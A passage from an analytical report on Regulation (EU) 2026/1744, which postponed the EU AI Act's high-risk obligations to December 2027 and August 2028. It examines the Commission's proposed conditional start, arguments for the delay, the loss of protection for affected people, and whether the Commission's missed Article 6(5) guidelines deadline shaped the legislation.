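| Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The longest possible delay was sixteen months for Annex III systems and twelve for Annex I systems. The Commission did not define "adequate". According to a recital, the measures might include harmonised standards, common specifications and Commission guidelines, but it is unclear whether all had to be ready.

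The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, arguing that the amendments were technical and left no policy options worth comparing. That argument is hard to accept for the postponement, because the Commission could have proposed fixed dates, a shorter delay, or a delay only for duties that depend on standards. Parliament and the Council later chose fixed dates.

### The Commission's control over the start date

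Under this proposal, the Commission would have decided whether support was adequate while also producing part of that support. This gave it less reason to hurry, because if it finished its guidelines late, it could adopt the decision late and the postponement would last longer.

The final dates limited the effect. A decision after 2 June 2027 would have made no difference for Annex III systems, because the duties would have started before the six months were up. The equivalent date for Annex I systems was 2 August 2027.

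The Commission could also have used its power to start the rules sooner. CADE's *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* points out that businesses would have faced a "moving target", since the Commission could trigger the compliance period whenever it found the support sufficient. If it had done so as soon as the amendment took effect in July 2026, providers of Annex III systems would have had to comply by late January 2027.

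There is no evidence that the Commission held back the Article 6 guidelines to prolong the postponement. Its proposal listed them first among the guidance under preparation. The conditional start never became law, so in February 2026 the Commission could at most have expected to benefit from it.

### The case for waiting

Supporters of a postponement argued that the duties should wait because the guidance and standards companies needed to comply were late. Duball reports that more than 110 EU businesses sought a two-year pause, largely on these grounds. Chamber of Progress, a US technology industry group, appealed to fairness in a statement quoted by Andrews, urging policymakers to give companies "the same breathing room they have afforded themselves".

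The claim that companies need this support is only partly true. Harmonised standards are voluntary, but a provider that does not use them has to show in some other way that its system meets the requirements. The need for the Article 6 guidelines varied from product to product. Legislators made a more modest claim in recital 40 of the amending regulation. They argued that the late support risked raising costs so much that the original date was no longer justified, which does not show that compliance was impossible.

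The shortage of conformity assessment bodies was a harder constraint, because a manufacturer that needs an outside check cannot lawfully sell its product if no designated body is available, however much it spends. Within Annex III, though, the shortage affects only biometric systems. Providers of recruitment or credit-scoring software assess their own systems, so the shortage was no reason to postpone their duties.

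Nobody seriously disputed that the support was late. CEN and CENELEC, the two standards bodies, had missed a deadline in autumn 2025 and were aiming for the end of 2026, several months after the Annex III duties were due to start. The Act also required member states to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025. Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance*, published after the Commission missed its second target, reports that several had still not done so. Andrews writes that enforcers had been signalling for months that neither they nor businesses were ready.

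The objection is that the Commission could have dealt with some of these delays itself. It could publish the classification guidelines without a new law, and Article 96 already provided for guidance on the high-risk requirements. The Commission was asking for more time partly because it had not finished this work.

How much extra time the delay could justify depends on which text is used as the starting point. If the six months that the Act allowed providers of Annex III systems ran from the May draft, they would end on 19 November 2026, only three and a half months later than planned. If they ran from a final text at the end of 2026, they would end in the middle of 2027.

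The delay to the standards justifies a longer postponement. If CEN and CENELEC had delivered them in autumn 2025, companies would have had roughly ten months to use them before August 2026. If the standards arrive at the end of 2026, the same interval would run to autumn 2027. This calculation is rough, but the result is close to the December 2027 date. The delay to the draft guidelines would not justify a postponement that long on its own.

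### What people lose in the meantime

Even if companies had good reason to want more time, postponing the rules leaves other people without the Act's protections for longer. A person whom ranking software rejects for a job in early 2027 does not have the protection of the requirements on data quality and human oversight. The Commission wrote that it did not expect its proposal to change the Act's impact on fundamental rights, because the proposal left the scope and the substantive requirements alone, but people cannot rely on those requirements until they apply.

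Legislators also postponed duties that have little to do with technical standards. For example, an employer must tell its workers before it uses a high-risk system at the workplace. It can do this without a harmonised standard, but it has to know whether the system is high-risk, so the late guidelines were a more relevant problem here than the late standards.

Some of the loss will continue after the postponement ends, because legislators also moved the cut-off for existing systems when they moved the start date. Systems launched before the cut-off are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A recruitment tool launched in March 2027 would have had to comply under the original timetable, but it can now stay outside the high-risk rules indefinitely if it undergoes no such change.

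Recital 39 applies the same treatment to further units of the same type and model, so the provider can keep selling the tool to new customers. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. The number of systems that will benefit is unknown. Many providers update their software often, and some updates will count as significant changes. Data protection and anti-discrimination law continue to apply.

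Andrews reports that EU lawmakers questioned how much large technology companies had influenced the proposal, which followed months of pressure from the US government for lighter rules. Roccia writes that civil society groups and some legislators attacked another part of the amendment, the plan to stop registering systems that providers declare exempt, as a possible enforcement loophole. She also reports that Parliament, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor opposed weaker duties on AI literacy, meaning staff's understanding of the AI they work with.

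Critics partly succeeded on those two points. Legislators kept the registration duty in a reduced form, and companies still have to support their staff's AI literacy. The postponement itself had broad support. Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 26 March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026).

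### From a conditional start to fixed dates

Parliament and the Council moved away from the conditional start early on. Roccia notes that a Council draft of 23 January and a Parliament draft report of 5 February both proposed fixed dates. These were 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, the final dates in the Commission's own proposal, and the Council then kept them in its negotiating mandate. Its announcement, reproduced by EACCNY, a transatlantic business chamber, says that member states "shared the sense of urgency" and broadly kept to the Commission's approach.

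Fixed dates removed the Commission's power to lengthen or shorten the postponement and let companies plan ahead. But the duties will start even if the standards or guidelines are still missing. Roccia adds that opinions differed on whether a firm date would help the standards bodies reach agreement.

Disagreement over Annex I, not the dates, held up the negotiations. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing on the legal website Mondaq, reports that observers had expected a deal in late April but that the institutions still disagreed over the annex. According to the negotiating text of 8 May, Parliament wanted to move all the product laws in Section A, including those on toys, lifts and medical devices, to Section B, where few of the AI Act's provisions apply directly. The final agreement moved only machinery.

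Negotiators reached the provisional deal in the early hours of 7 May, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on digital omnibus gets green light*. Parliament's lead committees approved it on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions.

Secondary sources give conflicting dates for some events. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, for instance, lists the announcement of the deal under 6 May and the Commission's proposal under 17 November. The Official Journal text of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 establishes the dates of the formal steps. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council took its decision on 29 June. The presidents of the two institutions signed the regulation on 8 July, the EU published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July.

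### Whether the regulation changed the guidelines deadline

The regulation left the date in Article 6(5) unchanged. The Commission's proposal, by contrast, would have postponed the first three sections of the Act's high-risk chapter, including Article 6, with no exception for paragraph 5. Read literally, it would have suspended the Commission's duty to publish the guidelines until the rules they explain began to apply.

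According to the negotiating text, Parliament added the words "with the exception of Article 6(5)". The Council's mandate did not contain them, but the final agreement kept them. The Commission therefore cannot use the postponement to excuse the missing guidelines.

The exception leaves Article 6(5) under the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026, six months after the deadline the paragraph itself sets. The original Act had the same mismatch. A lawyer for the Commission could argue that the duty did not bind it in February, but this reading would make the February date meaningless. The argument also cannot excuse the delay that has continued since 2 August.

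### What the missed deadline changed

The Commission published its proposal to postpone the high-risk rules two and a half months before it missed the guidelines deadline, so the missed deadline cannot have caused the proposal. Support for a delay was already growing in the summer of 2025, though Andrews recalls that Commission representatives were still promising to keep to the timetable. The standards bodies then missed their autumn deadline, and by November the Commission had changed its position.

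If Bertuzzi is right about the Commission's priorities, work on postponing the rules also helped to delay the guidelines explaining them.

The Commission may have known in November that it would miss the February date, and this may have been one of its reasons for proposing a postponement. Its memorandum mentions missing guidance, but the recital on the new dates refers to late standards, common specifications and "alternative guidance", which most naturally means guidance on how to comply where standards are missing. *Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing by Parliament's research service (EPRS), likewise describes the proposed deadlines as linked to the availability of harmonised standards.

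In July 2026 legislators justified the postponement in almost the same words the Commission had used when proposing it in November 2025, and the final dates were the same in the proposal and the law. The missed deadline therefore added nothing to the official reasons for the postponement or to its maximum length.

Duball nevertheless writes that the Commission's lag "played a key role" in the amendment's fast passage. He links this to lobbying over both missing guidance and missing standards, so it is hard to tell how much the guidelines mattered. He quotes no negotiator who gave the late guidelines as a reason for moving quickly. The calendar is a simpler explanation for the speed, because the Annex III duties would have started on 2 August, as originally scheduled, unless an amendment was in force by then. Agence Europe reports that Parliament and the Council both prioritised adoption before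 that date so that the duties could wait for the necessary standards.

The missing guidelines probably made a failure of the talks look worse. If the talks had collapsed in May, providers of Annex III systems would have had no harmonised standards and only draft guidelines on classification, published 75 days before their duties began. If the guidelines had been on time, opponents of the postponement could at least have replied that companies knew which systems the rules covered. Chamber of Progress's argument about breathing room also became more persuasive once the Commission had missed its own legal deadline.

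The missed deadline may have had more influence on how legislators treated the Commission than on the switch to fixed dates. Parliament's exception for Article 6(5) appears in the position it adopted in March, after the Commission had missed both of its February targets. Recital 40 of the final law also contains a request, absent from the proposal, that the Commission have support measures in place "in due time" to avoid further delays. The switch to fixed dates is harder to attribute to the missed deadline, because the Council draft of 23 January came ten days before it. MLex had reported the coming delay on 21 January, but that left very little time for the news to change the Council's text.

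Legislators would very likely have postponed the rules even if the Commission had published the guidelines on 2 February, because the standards would still have been missing in August and several countries would still have lacked authorities. If only the guidelines had been missing, an extension of a few months would have restored the preparation time provided for in the Act.
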